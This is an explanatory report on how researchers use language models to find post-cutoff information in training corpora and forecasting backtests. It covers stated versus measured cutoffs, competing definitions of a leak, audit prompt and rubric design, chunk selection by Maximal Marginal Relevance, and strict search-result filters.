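# Using language models to find post-cutoff information in datasets, and how far to trust their verdicts

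## Cutoff dates, contaminated data and models used as graders

A language model learns from a large training corpus of text. Its developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date of the latest text they meant to include. Most users can treat this date as a warning that the model may be out of date, but some research needs the corpus to contain nothing later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a model with a training cutoff of 31 December 1930, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of older English text, partly to see whether such a model could anticipate later events and inventions. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, some with the wrong year. The name alone might have been a lucky guess, since Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, but the laws could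 not have been.

Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering of the corpus, which they had screened with a classifier based on short word sequences. They say later text can get in when a modern document has the wrong date in its catalogue record, or when an old book includes a newer introduction or footnote. The released 13-billion-parameter model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

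To find such passages, researchers now often ask a second language model whether the text contains anything from after a chosen date. This date, called the information cutoff, is the same as the training cutoff for talkie's corpus. The two usually differ in forecasting tests, because a researcher may want a model trained up to 2024 to answer as if it were still November 2021. The model may then recall the outcomes of some questions instead of predicting them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) identifies these as the questions whose outcomes became known after the information cutoff but before the training cutoff.

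### Stated cutoffs and measured ones

A model's published training cutoff is a poor guide to what it can answer. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished this reported cutoff from the effective one. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They took the month a model predicted best as its effective cutoff. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet the models best predicted versions from around mid-2019. Searching the corpus, the researchers found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the software meant to remove near-duplicates had missed many of them.

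Later work used questions instead of text prediction. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they list a declared cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023, and a cutoff of September 2021 obtained by asking the model. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and its declared cutoff is January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that separate phases of training explain the two drops, but they could not check this.

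In all these cases the model's knowledge ends before the stated date, which inconveniences users but doesn't harm a forecasting test. Knowledge that extends past the stated date does harm the test, because the model may have already seen the answers. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance by the month in which each fact became public, then located the month when a model's accuracy reaches its later low level. That month was June 2026 for both GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoff is February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is the end of April. The actual gaps may be smaller, because the measured month marks the end of a decline, and resampling the questions moved Sol's date anywhere between March and June, though it left Astra's unchanged. A vendor may also publish more than one date. Anthropic gives February 2025 for Claude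 Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 for its training data, so a test that starts in March 2025 based on the earlier date has five months of possible exposure.

A model's measured cutoff also depends on which facts the questions ask about. Meta gives Llama 3.3 70B a cutoff of December 2023, and on the news questions used by Pęzik and colleagues, its scores last dropped in September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and it did no better than chance on data from after mid-2021.

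Asking the model what it knows doesn't help much either. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5 choose between options that paired each value with "I know this" or "I do not know this". When asked a separate plain question about the facts it had marked as unknown, it still picked the right value 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged. The model's release date is a firmer bound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for models whose weights stay fixed after release. Even then, a developer can add newer facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

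### Test questions and later information

Researchers use "contamination" for two problems that call for different searches. In test-set contamination, the training corpus contains a benchmark's questions, often with their answers, so a high score may reflect memory of the test. The other problem is post-cutoff information, which is text that did not exist or was not public on the information cutoff date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) treats it as a temporal form of test-set contamination. Its example is a model that reads a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 and appears to infer that inflation will rise, when its training text already included commentary from 2022. Zhang and Stadie stress that this can happen without any test question in the corpus; ordinary news reports are enough.

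Someone looking for test-set contamination can search the corpus for strings that match the test questions, but there is no comparable list of everything that happened after 1930. Modern documents misdated as old can also bring test questions into the corpus. Levine and colleagues call models like talkie free of contamination by construction, since a corpus from 1930 cannot contain a Python programming test, but this holds only as long as the corpus has no such misdated documents.

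Economists have a name for the resulting error. Lookahead bias occurs when an analysis predicts something that nobody could have predicted from the information it was supposed to use. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it by splitting an outcome Y into two parts:

Y = μ + ε

Here μ is the best prediction that the permitted information allows, and ε is the remainder, which is by definition unpredictable from that information. A forecast that uses only the permitted information cannot correlate with ε, so a nonzero covariance between the two means the forecast used other information.

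In practice ε can't be observed directly, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for events that should be unpredictable. They gave a model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for the risks each firm would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the outputs. In a second experiment, a model given the candidates' biographies picked the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy. They also point out that a corpus can reveal later events without containing any later text. If it is built from old news about firms that are still in business today, every article is authentic, but the selection reveals which firms survived.

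### Forecasting events that have already happened

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues note, and by then the model may be obsolete. Most researchers therefore use retrospective forecasting, also called backtesting, in which they ask questions whose outcomes are known and restrict the system to evidence from before the information cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well a search engine's date filter enforces that restriction. They used resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and set each cutoff to the day the question opened.

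One question, with a cutoff of 18 November 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. The filtered search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A system that reads this page can copy the answer instead of forecasting it, and its score then measures reading comprehension.

One such page is enough, and a system may read many. El Lahib and colleagues retrieved about 100 pages per question. If 1% of pages gave the answer away and were scattered at random, the chance that all 100 pages were clean would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so about 63% of questions would have at least one leaking page. Real leaks cluster on some questions, which lowers that share, but a small percentage of leaking pages can still affect a large percentage of questions.

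### Why researchers turn to a model auditor

Checking the date attached to each document doesn't reliably exclude post-cutoff information, because a web page can keep its early timestamp through later updates. The NATO page is one example, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the same reason for adding a model that reads the content after the date filter has run. Dates in historical archives can also mislead. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, calls the catalogue dates it started from unreliable. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a model built on Chinese texts from before 1424, whose builder later found an eighteenth-century editorial layer in 19% of the documents.

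Searching for a list of tell-tale words takes little compute, even on large datasets, but it flags some clean text and misses some contaminated text. The Polish team had to drop "stalin" from its list because it was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were all in use by 1918. A list would also miss a sentence about "the only president to win four elections", which uses only words that were ordinary in 1930 but can't have been written before November 1944. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) raises the possibility that a historical model has absorbed social values from after its cutoff, which is harder to detect because there is no event or name to search for.

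People can catch paraphrase, but they read slowly. Talkie's corpus contains very roughly 195 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to read it. So usually a model reads everything and people check a sample. El Lahib and colleagues had a model score some 73,000 web pages and labelled 134 documents by hand. In *OracleProto* (2026), a model read 10,000 search results and human reviewers checked 1,137 of them.

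Search rankings can leak post-cutoff information, and an auditor who sees one page at a time cannot notice it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may be genuine, but their high ranking probably reflects later events.

### Models as graders

A model auditor is one kind of model grader, a language model that scores or classifies text by following written instructions. The method's common name, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They had already tried the method in a blog post, and other groups were doing similar things. They needed to rate chatbots' answers to open-ended questions without paying people to read them all. GPT-4's preferences agreed with those of human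 raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish pairwise comparison, where the grader picks the better of two answers, from single-answer grading, where it scores one answer. Pairwise comparison reveals small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single-answer grading scales easily, but the scores may shift when a different model does the grading. An audit for leaks has to use single-answer grading because the grader must judge whether a particular text contains later information and has nothing to compare it with.

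A grading prompt can include a reference answer. In a small test on mathematics problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. El Lahib and colleagues similarly include the question's actual outcome in their auditor's prompt, but someone auditing a training corpus has no outcome to supply.

A score means little without a rubric, the written scale that defines each value. The rubric in the web audit just mentioned runs from 0, for a page with no relevant later information, to 4, for a page that reveals the answer. The auditor's verdict is the score or label it returns.

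The 80% figure from 2023 concerns which of two chatbot answers people prefer. There is no reason to expect the same figure when a model dates a claim, so each new use needs its own check. Pęzik and colleagues used a model to mark the answers in their cutoff benchmark. They compared its marks with those of two human annotators on 500 questions and got Cohen's kappa values (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 and 0.83.

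### Counting an auditor's errors

An auditor produces a false positive when it flags a clean text and a false negative when it misses a leak. As a made-up example, suppose an auditor reads 100 chunks, where a chunk is the text sent to the model in one request, and careful human readers then check whether each one contains a leak.

| | Contains a leak | Contains no leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
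| Auditor flags it | 8 | 4 (false positives) | 12 |
| Auditor passes it | 2 (false negatives) | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of chunks with a leak, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged chunks that contain a leak, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real leaks that the auditor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The auditor is right about 94 of the 100 chunks, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 90.

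Precision also depends on how common leaks are. The same auditor catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 4 in 90 clean chunks. If only 10 of 1,000 chunks contain a leak, it still finds 8 of them, but it also flags about 44 of the 990 clean chunks, so precision drops to 8 out of 52, or 15%. A corpus builder with text to spare might be happy to discard all 52, but reporting a leakage rate of 5.2% would overstate the true rate of 1% fivefold.

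Precision is easier to check than recall, because a person only has to read what the auditor flagged. Checking recall requires searching for leaks among the 948 chunks it passed.

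## What counts as information from after the cutoff

To count an auditor's false positives, you first have to define a leak. Researchers define it differently, largely because a single passage can have several dates.

Suppose a web article gives Apple's revenue for its 2019 financial year, $260.2 billion. The passage has four dates: the event date (28 September 2019, when the financial year ended), the disclosure date (30 October 2019, when Apple released the figure), the publication date (November 2019) and the date of last change (2022). With an information cutoff of 15 October 2019, the figure counts as a leak by its disclosure date but not by its event date. With a cutoff at the end of 2020, only the last edit falls after it, and the auditor has to decide whether that edit matters when the figure itself predates the cutoff.

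People and models easily confuse the first two dates, especially in finance. *TEMPO* (2026), which presents a way of training models to respect a cutoff, uses a second model to catch dates that are too early for the kind of fact. For example, full-year results can't come out before the year ends, and quarterly earnings usually appear one to two months after the quarter closes.

### How much the choice of date matters

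*The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) measured the effect in weather-based forecasts for the British electricity market, where records are unusually precise. Each of 128,656 forecast runs has three timestamps: when its weather model started, when customers could first see the forecast, and when its values stopped changing. Traders in the day-ahead auction can use only what they have by 09:50 UK time. A researcher using an archive to reconstruct what traders had will probably ask for the latest run issued before the auction closed, but "issued" refers to when the weather model started, not when customers could first see the forecast.

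The table uses median delays for the 06:00 run of GFS, an American weather model.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | Winter auction, closes 09:50 UTC | Summer auction, closes 08:50 UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model starts | 06:00 | Before | Before |
| Customers can see the forecast | about 09:36 | Before | After |
| Values stop changing | about 11:13 | After | After |

Choosing a forecast by its start time picks one that traders did not yet have on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The rates differ because the weather model runs on the same UTC schedule all year, while the auction moves with the British clocks. For six of the ten weather-model configurations, this error occurred on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions Alfalah examined. Even in winter, the archived forecast may differ from the one traders had, because the archive keeps only final values and some may have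 changed after the auction closed.

Company accounts have the same problem over longer periods. Enron later restated its earnings for 1998–2001, and Paleka and colleagues point out that many data providers no longer hold the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 that looks up Enron's 1999 profit may therefore get a number labelled 1999 that no investor had at the time. Restricting a data tool to observations dated before the cutoff doesn't remove these revisions, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges of its own tools.

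When news is misdated, the error is often only a few days. For *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that supplies news events to forecasting models, experts compared 500 automatically retrieved dates with the dates on which the information first became public. Only 305 matched, and 43 let in later information. A fact-checking step with two model agents cut the 43 to 8, and 5 of those 8 were off by one day.

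### Three working definitions

El Lahib and colleagues define post-cutoff information as any event, data point or entity that did not exist, or was not public knowledge, before the cutoff. They explicitly include revelations after the cutoff about earlier events that had been secret.

The *OracleProto* audit uses a narrower test. Reviewers count a search result as a leak if it reports that something happened after the cutoff, judging by the date of the event. The audit permits schedules, predictions and speculation about later events. The paper also describes a stricter filter that removes search results before the forecasting model sees them. It drops even schedules and speculation tied to a later date, and anything doubtful. In a comparison of four forecasting models, the filter kept only 40–43% of the results, and an unknown share of those it removed would have passed the audit.

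Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, judge single claims instead of pages. They audit the reasons a forecasting model gives for its prediction, after splitting those reasons into separate factual statements. For each claim c they define a date:

τ(c) = the earliest time at which c is public knowledge or follows from public knowledge

A claim c leaks if τ(c), the earliest date on which it could be publicly known, is later than the cutoff. A timeless truth, such as a mathematical definition, has τ(c) = −∞ and can never leak. The forecasting system TimeSPEC applies this test to its own claims, using the earliest date on which each one "could be publicly verified".

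The general definition makes τ the date the information was disclosed, but the rule for assigning it depends on the type of claim. A company's revenue, such as Apple's $260.2 billion in one of the paper's examples, gets the date of its public release. A cited article gets its publication date, and a comparison gets the latest source date among the things compared. A discrete event normally gets the date it happened, which works for a football match but would contradict the general definition if the event stayed secret for years.

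Vague or missing dates also need a convention. Zhang and colleagues read "2023" as 31 December 2023, so with a cutoff of 1 July, a claim about that year can count as a leak even if it concerns something from February. Reading dates as late as possible tends to overstate leakage. *TEMPO* treats any claim without a stated source date as clean, which tends to understate leakage.

### Hard examples

A page that reports the result of an election held well after the cutoff counts as post-cutoff information under all three definitions. The definitions differ on less direct material. The papers explicitly cover only some of the cases below, and the other verdicts follow from the papers' wording.

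| Example | El Lahib and colleagues | *OracleProto* audit | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copyright 2024" footer, cutoff in 2021 | Later information, but irrelevant | No leak, since it reports no event | Leak, if a model cites it as a claim |
| Election date announced before the cutoff | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Election date announced after the cutoff | Leak | No leak, as a schedule | Leak |
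| Correct forecast made before the cutoff | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Correct forecast made after the cutoff | Leak | No leak, as a prediction | Leak |
| Earlier event in a file declassified after the cutoff | Leak | No leak | Leak |
| Average climate, from earlier records | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| Complete timeline that omits an event | Leak | No leak from the omission | Leak, if a model states the conclusion |
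| "First World War" in a reprinted book, cutoff in 1930 | Unclear | No leak | No leak |
| Modern vocabulary or values, no later fact | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

El Lahib and colleagues count the footer as post-cutoff information but give it the lowest score on their severity scale. An audit that reports only whether a page contains post-cutoff information could put that page in the same category as one that reveals the answer, so it helps to assess importance separately from presence.

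An announced date is clean only if it was announced before the cutoff. On 22 May 2024 the British prime minister called a general election for 4 July. If the cutoff is 1 June, a page listing that date is clean under all three definitions, although the election is still to come. If the cutoff is 1 May, nobody outside government could have known the date, but the *OracleProto* audit would still pass a calendar entry for 4 July because it permits schedules regardless of when they became public. It would flag a sentence reporting the prime minister's announcement, because the announcement is a realised fact from 22 May.

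Paleka and colleagues found a case of this kind. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, but when a system prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The date became public on 8 November. But newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October, so the researchers could not rule out that the model had guessed correctly.

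A forecast that comes true is not necessarily a leak. One *OracleProto* question asked which teams would reach the 2026 Champions League final, and a model relied partly on a published forecast that favoured Arsenal and Bayern Munich. Arsenal reached the final and Bayern did not, but *OracleProto* treats the forecast as permissible evidence whether or not it was correct. A forecast written after the cutoff can leak information, because its author may have known about injuries and results that the model was not supposed to see. The audit's wording doesn't distinguish between forecasts written before and after the cutoff.

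Declassified files are the clearest example of information that became public long after the event it describes. British codebreakers read German Enigma messages during the Second World War, but the government kept the work secret until the 1970s. Hardly any reader in 1950 could have known about it, so a sentence about it in a corpus that should end in 1950 is a leak if the model is meant to have only the public knowledge of that year. A test based on event dates misses this leak because the codebreaking took place before the cutoff. Testing by disclosure date is harder because the auditor also has to know when the secret came out.

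In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, two model auditors disagreed about a travel page on typical weather in Dijon. The cutoff was in March 2025, and the page mentioned June 2025. Gemini 3 Flash flagged the page as describing weather after the cutoff, while Grok 4.1 Fast cleared it. Grok was right under all three definitions, because typical June weather can be worked out from earlier records. The paper counts specific observed events as leaks, but not generic or scheduled references such as the one on the Dijon page. Some averages do contain observations from after a cutoff, however. For example, nobody could have calculated a complete 1991–2020 average before 2021.

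Omissions are harder to handle. One question in El Lahib and colleagues' study, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The date-filtered search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it. The later entries are post-cutoff information in any case, but the absence of a war is what helps answer the question. The researchers count an omission only when the source is clearly comprehensive, and they never score it as highly as an explicit answer. The *OracleProto* criterion requires a stated fact, so it would not flag the omission alone. Zhang and colleagues would not judge the page, but they would flag a claim by the forecasting model that no war had broken out by 2024.

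If a book supposedly from before 1930 uses the name "First World War", an editor may have changed the text for a reprint, since the name seems to require knowledge of a second war. The name alone doesn't prove this, because Charles Repington, a British journalist, published a book called *The First World War* in 1920. A test based on the date of the event would not flag the name, because the war ended in 1918, and it is debatable whether a name is an "entity" in the sense El Lahib and colleagues intend. An auditor does better to treat the name as a reason to check the edition.

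### Modern style without later facts

None of the definitions covers text that merely sounds modern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published in 1905–1914 in the same style. They then used a smaller model, trained on dated American texts, to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period prose. One continuation, supposedly from 1913, mentioned no datable event but discussed the needs of "wildlife and candid human photography".

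This matters more to someone who wants a model to reason like a person of the period than to someone testing whether it can predict an election. A wider definition would also be hard to apply, even for experts. Underwood and colleagues asked three experts to judge whether model-written passages were plausible for 1914. After calibration and discussion, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.554, and they often had to look things up. Some differences were factual, such as whether a passage explained the disease beriberi as a fungal infection or a nutritional deficiency. Others were matters of attitude, and the experts had no clear standard for how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

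A second group had the easier task of picking the one genuine passage out of four, a comparison that corpus auditors can rarely make. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### A result published on the last permitted day

A definition should also specify whether material from the cutoff day is allowed. *OracleProto* allows it, and sets each cutoff to the day before the question's recorded resolution date. One question was about the top three finishers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so material dated up to 7 June was allowed, including a report from that day that already named all three.

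At its default setting, GPT-5.3 Codex answered without searching and got no credit in any of its three attempts. At its low reasoning setting, it searched twice, found the report and gave the exact answer all three times. Under the paper's rules this was not a leak, because the fact was dated 7 June, the same day as the cutoff, but the question no longer required a forecast.

Zhang and colleagues' general formula would also let the report through, because it flags only dates later than the cutoff. But they have a separate rule that the outcome a model is supposed to predict always counts as a leak, and that rule would catch the report. El Lahib and colleagues require information to have been public before the cutoff date, so with the same cutoff they would count the report as a leak.

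The Monaco question stayed in the benchmark because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would have changed the set used to score them. The paper does accept outcomes that someone has already settled but not yet announced. A forecaster can still try to predict a prize winner, for example, even if the jury voted before the cutoff. But because the audit relies on event dates, a reviewer could date the jury's choice by the vote and let through a later page that reveals the winner.

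### Why an early date doesn't guarantee early content

A document dated before the cutoff can still contain later information. Date filters exclude all such information only if several premises hold, and each of them can fail. In the table, the missile examples and the timeline come from El Lahib and colleagues, and the Nobel Prize and "jan 6" examples come from Paleka and colleagues.

| Premise | Where it fails |
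|---|---|
| The date attached to the document is right | A page dated 14 January 2024 highlights the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October; a timeline running to 2025 passes a filter set to October 2021 |
| The document was public on that date | A secret file from 1943 stays classified until the 1970s |
| Nobody has changed the text since | A missile database that went online in 2017 lists launches up to 2023; a reprinted book has "First World War" in a new heading |
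| Everything on the page is as old as the main text | A 2016 article sits beside a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023; an old page has a "Copyright 2024" footer |
| The answer was still unknown at the cutoff | A report on the last permitted day names the top three in Monaco |
| The selection of documents reveals nothing | A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 favours an article on how the Electoral College works |

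A genuinely old document can contain an election date announced before the cutoff, a forecast made before it or an average from earlier records. None of these breaks these premises, so an auditor who flags every mention of a later year will discard such documents needlessly. Modern vocabulary in a supposedly old book suggests that a premise has failed, most likely because the date is wrong or someone has rewritten the text.

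Whether other text on an article's page matters depends on what the audit is checking. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, one question had a cutoff of 27 April 2025, and a search returned an August 2024 report on the conflict in Ethiopia. The page also had a link titled "Ethiopia situation update (30 April 2025)". Gemini kept the page and Grok flagged it, which the paper counts as Grok's mistake because the report itself contained nothing from after the cutoff. That is fair if the audit covers only the article, but the link is later information if the audit covers everything the forecasting model reads, though it reveals only that another update exists.

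Removing an updated page also doesn't recreate the evidence available at the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that the original version may have pointed towards the wrong outcome. A forecaster working at the time would have read that version and perhaps been misled, but the system in the backtest never sees it, so the system may look more capable than it is.

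## How an audit prompt works

Researchers apply a definition to thousands of pages by writing it into a prompt, the instructions a model receives along with each text. El Lahib and colleagues published their full prompt and sent gpt-oss-120b one request per web page.

### From the auditor's role to the score

The prompt assigns the model the role of an "expert Data Contamination Auditor". The model has to detect information from after the cutoff and judge how much that information would help someone answer a particular forecasting question. It receives so much besides the page because it has to make this second judgment. The table shows the inputs for the NATO question described earlier.

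| Input | For the NATO question | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will another state join before 2024? | Determines which facts are relevant |
| Background | NATO has 30 members, the latest being North Macedonia in March 2020 | Describes the situation before the cutoff |
| Resolution criteria | A state must formally join between 1 January 2021 and 1 January 2024 | Separates a hint from a decisive fact |
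| Resolved answer | Yes | Helps identify text that gives the answer away |
| Information cutoff | 18 November 2021 | Separates permitted text from leaks |
| Text chunk | The page, or passages from it | The text to audit |

The criteria matter when a page comes close to giving the answer. A report that Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022 is strong evidence, but it doesn't settle whether Finland formally became a member.

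Next, the prompt defines post-cutoff information and gives the model a two-step procedure. The model first scans the text for anything that originated after the cutoff. This includes mentions of things that did not exist at the cutoff and later disclosures of old secrets, either of which may appear without a late date. The model then scores what it found on the scale from 0 to 4.

Scanning first helps because relevant text is often permissible. An article from early November 2021 about Finland's cooperation with NATO bears directly on the question, and a model that only rated how much the page gives away might score it highly. Under the two-step procedure, the article should score 0 because the scan finds nothing in it from after the cutoff. However, the model does both steps in a single request, so nothing forces it to keep them separate.

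El Lahib and colleagues anchored the scale with examples for an invented question about whether countries X and Y will ratify Treaty Z by 2024, with a cutoff of 15 January 2021. A "Copyright 2024" notice scores 0, and news that the treaty's secretariat has renamed a working group scores 1. Evidence that X joined a related initiative in 2023 scores 2, and a ratification bill in X's parliament scores 3. A complete official timeline that shows X ratifying and doesn't list Y also scores 3. The only example that scores 4 is an official registry that shows X ratifying and lists Y as ineligible.

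All of these examples contain post-cutoff information and mention 2023 or 2024. They show the model how to grade a leak but give it little help in detecting one. The prompt has no example of a clean text that looks suspicious, such as a schedule published before the cutoff, or of a leak without a date.

The researchers arrived at this wording by reading the model's outputs at each score, adding examples and checking the results against their 134 hand-labelled documents. They measured the auditor's agreement with people on the same documents, so the prompt may have been partly fitted to them.

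The model must reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The first field, `reasoning`, lists every piece of post-cutoff information the model found, with a score and an explanation for each. A true-or-false field records whether the page contains any such information, and the last field gives the page's score.

The order of the fields can affect the verdict because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If the score came first, the explanation could justify it but not influence it. The order probably matters less for gpt-oss-120b, which works through a problem before starting its reply. The explanation also helps a human reviewer, who can check whether the listed facts are on the page, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its score.

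The page's score is the highest score given to any single piece of information on it. An average would give a page with one decisive 4 and nine 0s only 0.4. But the maximum ignores the combined effect of weaker hints, so three pieces that score 2 leave the page at 2 even if together they would persuade a forecaster. In the registry example, a model that treats X's ratification and Y's ineligibility as separate pieces may give each a 3, and the page then gets a 3 instead of the intended 4.

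El Lahib and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a second run could return a different score.

### One chunk from start to finish

Suppose the question is whether the (invented) Karlsund Bridge will open to traffic before 1 January 2024. The information cutoff is 1 March 2022, when the bridge was still under construction, and the resolved answer is yes. The auditor receives this text:

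> In January 2022 the builder said it expected to open the Karlsund Bridge in late 2023. The county appointed a new transport director in April 2022. In June 2023 a crane lifted the last section of the deck into place. Related: Karlsund Bridge tolls raise 2 million kroner in first week (21 October 2023). © 2025 Karlsund Courier

An output that follows the instructions would look like this:

```json
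{
  "reasoning": "Post-cutoff information: (1) April 2022: the county appoints a transport director. On topic, but no help with the opening date. Score 1. (2) June 2023: a crane places the last deck section. Strong evidence for an opening before 2024. Score 3. (3) 21 October 2023: a headline reports the first week of tolls, so the bridge has opened. Score 4. (4) Copyright 2025: irrelevant. Score 0. The builder's forecast dates from January 2022 and does not count.",
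  "contains_post_cutoff_info": true,
  "leakage_score": 4
}
```

The verdict depends on one headline in a box of related links. Without it, the highest score would be 3, for the deck section. A page with only the builder's forecast and the copyright notice would get `true` with a score of 0, while a page with no later information would also score 0 but get `false`.

### Long pages

El Lahib and colleagues send pages under 7,680 tokens (very roughly 5,800 words) to the auditor whole. They cut longer pages into 256-token segments (about 190 words each) and send at most 30 of them in one request.

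They choose the segments by Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method that Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998 for reordering documents and producing summaries. It picks one segment at a time, favouring text that is relevant (here presumably to the forecasting question) and penalising text that resembles a segment it has already picked. In each round the next segment is the one with the highest value of

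λ × sim(c, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(c, s)

where c is the candidate segment, q is the question and s stands for each segment already picked. The function sim measures how close two texts are in meaning. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares the two lists, with a value of 1 if they point in the same direction. The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and variety, and El Lahib and colleagues set it to 0.7.

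Here is a made-up second round, after the method has picked segment A, which has a similarity of 0.80 to the question.

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: nearly the same news as A | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.546 − 0.285 = 0.261 |
| C: plans for the toll | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.420 − 0.090 = 0.330 |
| D: readers' comments, one from a driver who has crossed the bridge | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.280 − 0.060 = 0.220 |

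C ranks above B, although B is more relevant, because B mostly repeats A. D ranks last, although it contains the only leak. D may still be included if there are 30 places, but a 50,000-token page has 196 segments, so the auditor would read only about 15% of it. The auditor would miss a leak in the rest, so the page can score 0 despite containing one.

El Lahib and colleagues list this risk among their study's limitations. It is probably smaller for decisive leaks than for faint ones, since a passage that states the answer will usually resemble the question.

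Selection can also separate an event from its date. If a timeline has "2023" as a heading in one segment and the event in the next, the auditor may receive only the event. Omissions also become harder to judge, because an event that seems missing from a long timeline may be in a segment the auditor never received.

The audit misses any leak outside the 30 segments it covers. Such a leak could change the forecast if the forecasting model opens the full page, but not if the model receives only those 30 segments.

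### A filter that sees neither question nor answer

El Lahib and colleagues audit pages to measure how often they leak post-cutoff information. The filter in *OracleProto* removes search results during a forecasting test, after the search engine has applied its own date limit.

The filter is a small Qwen model. For each search result, it receives the cutoff date, the title, the web address, the publication date, the extracted text and the raw page if available. It never receives the question, the possible answers, the correct answer or the forecasting model's messages, and it has no search tool. It outputs "keep" or "drop" and a short reason, which the forecasting model doesn't receive.

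The filter is much stricter than the scoring prompt because it bans anything tied to a later time. It would drop the bridge article just for mentioning the transport director's appointment, although that fact is useless to a forecaster. It would also drop an article that contained only the builder's forecast from January 2022, because the forecast mentions late 2023, which is after the cutoff.

When the filter drops a result, it removes all of it, including the title and address, either of which could reveal an outcome. If the filter drops every result of a search, the system also deletes the search provider's summary.

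Models sometimes return broken JSON or an invalid verdict. The system can retry after a temporary failure, but it removes any result that still has no valid verdict, which engineers call failing closed. It also removes results the model refuses to judge. In a comparison involving 61,281 search results, the filter's provider refused to judge 15 under its content policy, and the researchers dropped all 15.

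Such a filter is cheap to run. *OracleProto* records 333,009 filter requests in one accounting period at a cost of about $114, or a little over 3 cents per hundred. Losing evidence is a bigger problem than the expense. In one trial on a question about which series would be nominated for a 2026 Hugo Award, GPT-OSS 120B searched four times and the filter kept only 4 of the 20 results, most of them about nomination procedures and eligibility. Some of the other 16 may have been real leaks, but removing them all left the forecasting model with little evidence.

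### Dating one claim at a time

In the claim-by-claim audits used by Zhang and colleagues and by *TEMPO*, the forecasting model must list the facts behind its prediction, each with the date it became public. Because models often get these dates wrong, a second model checks and corrects them. A fixed rule then compares each date with the cutoff.

The checking model therefore only has to supply a date, which a reviewer can verify more easily than a severity score. In principle, the same dates could work for a different cutoff without more model calls.

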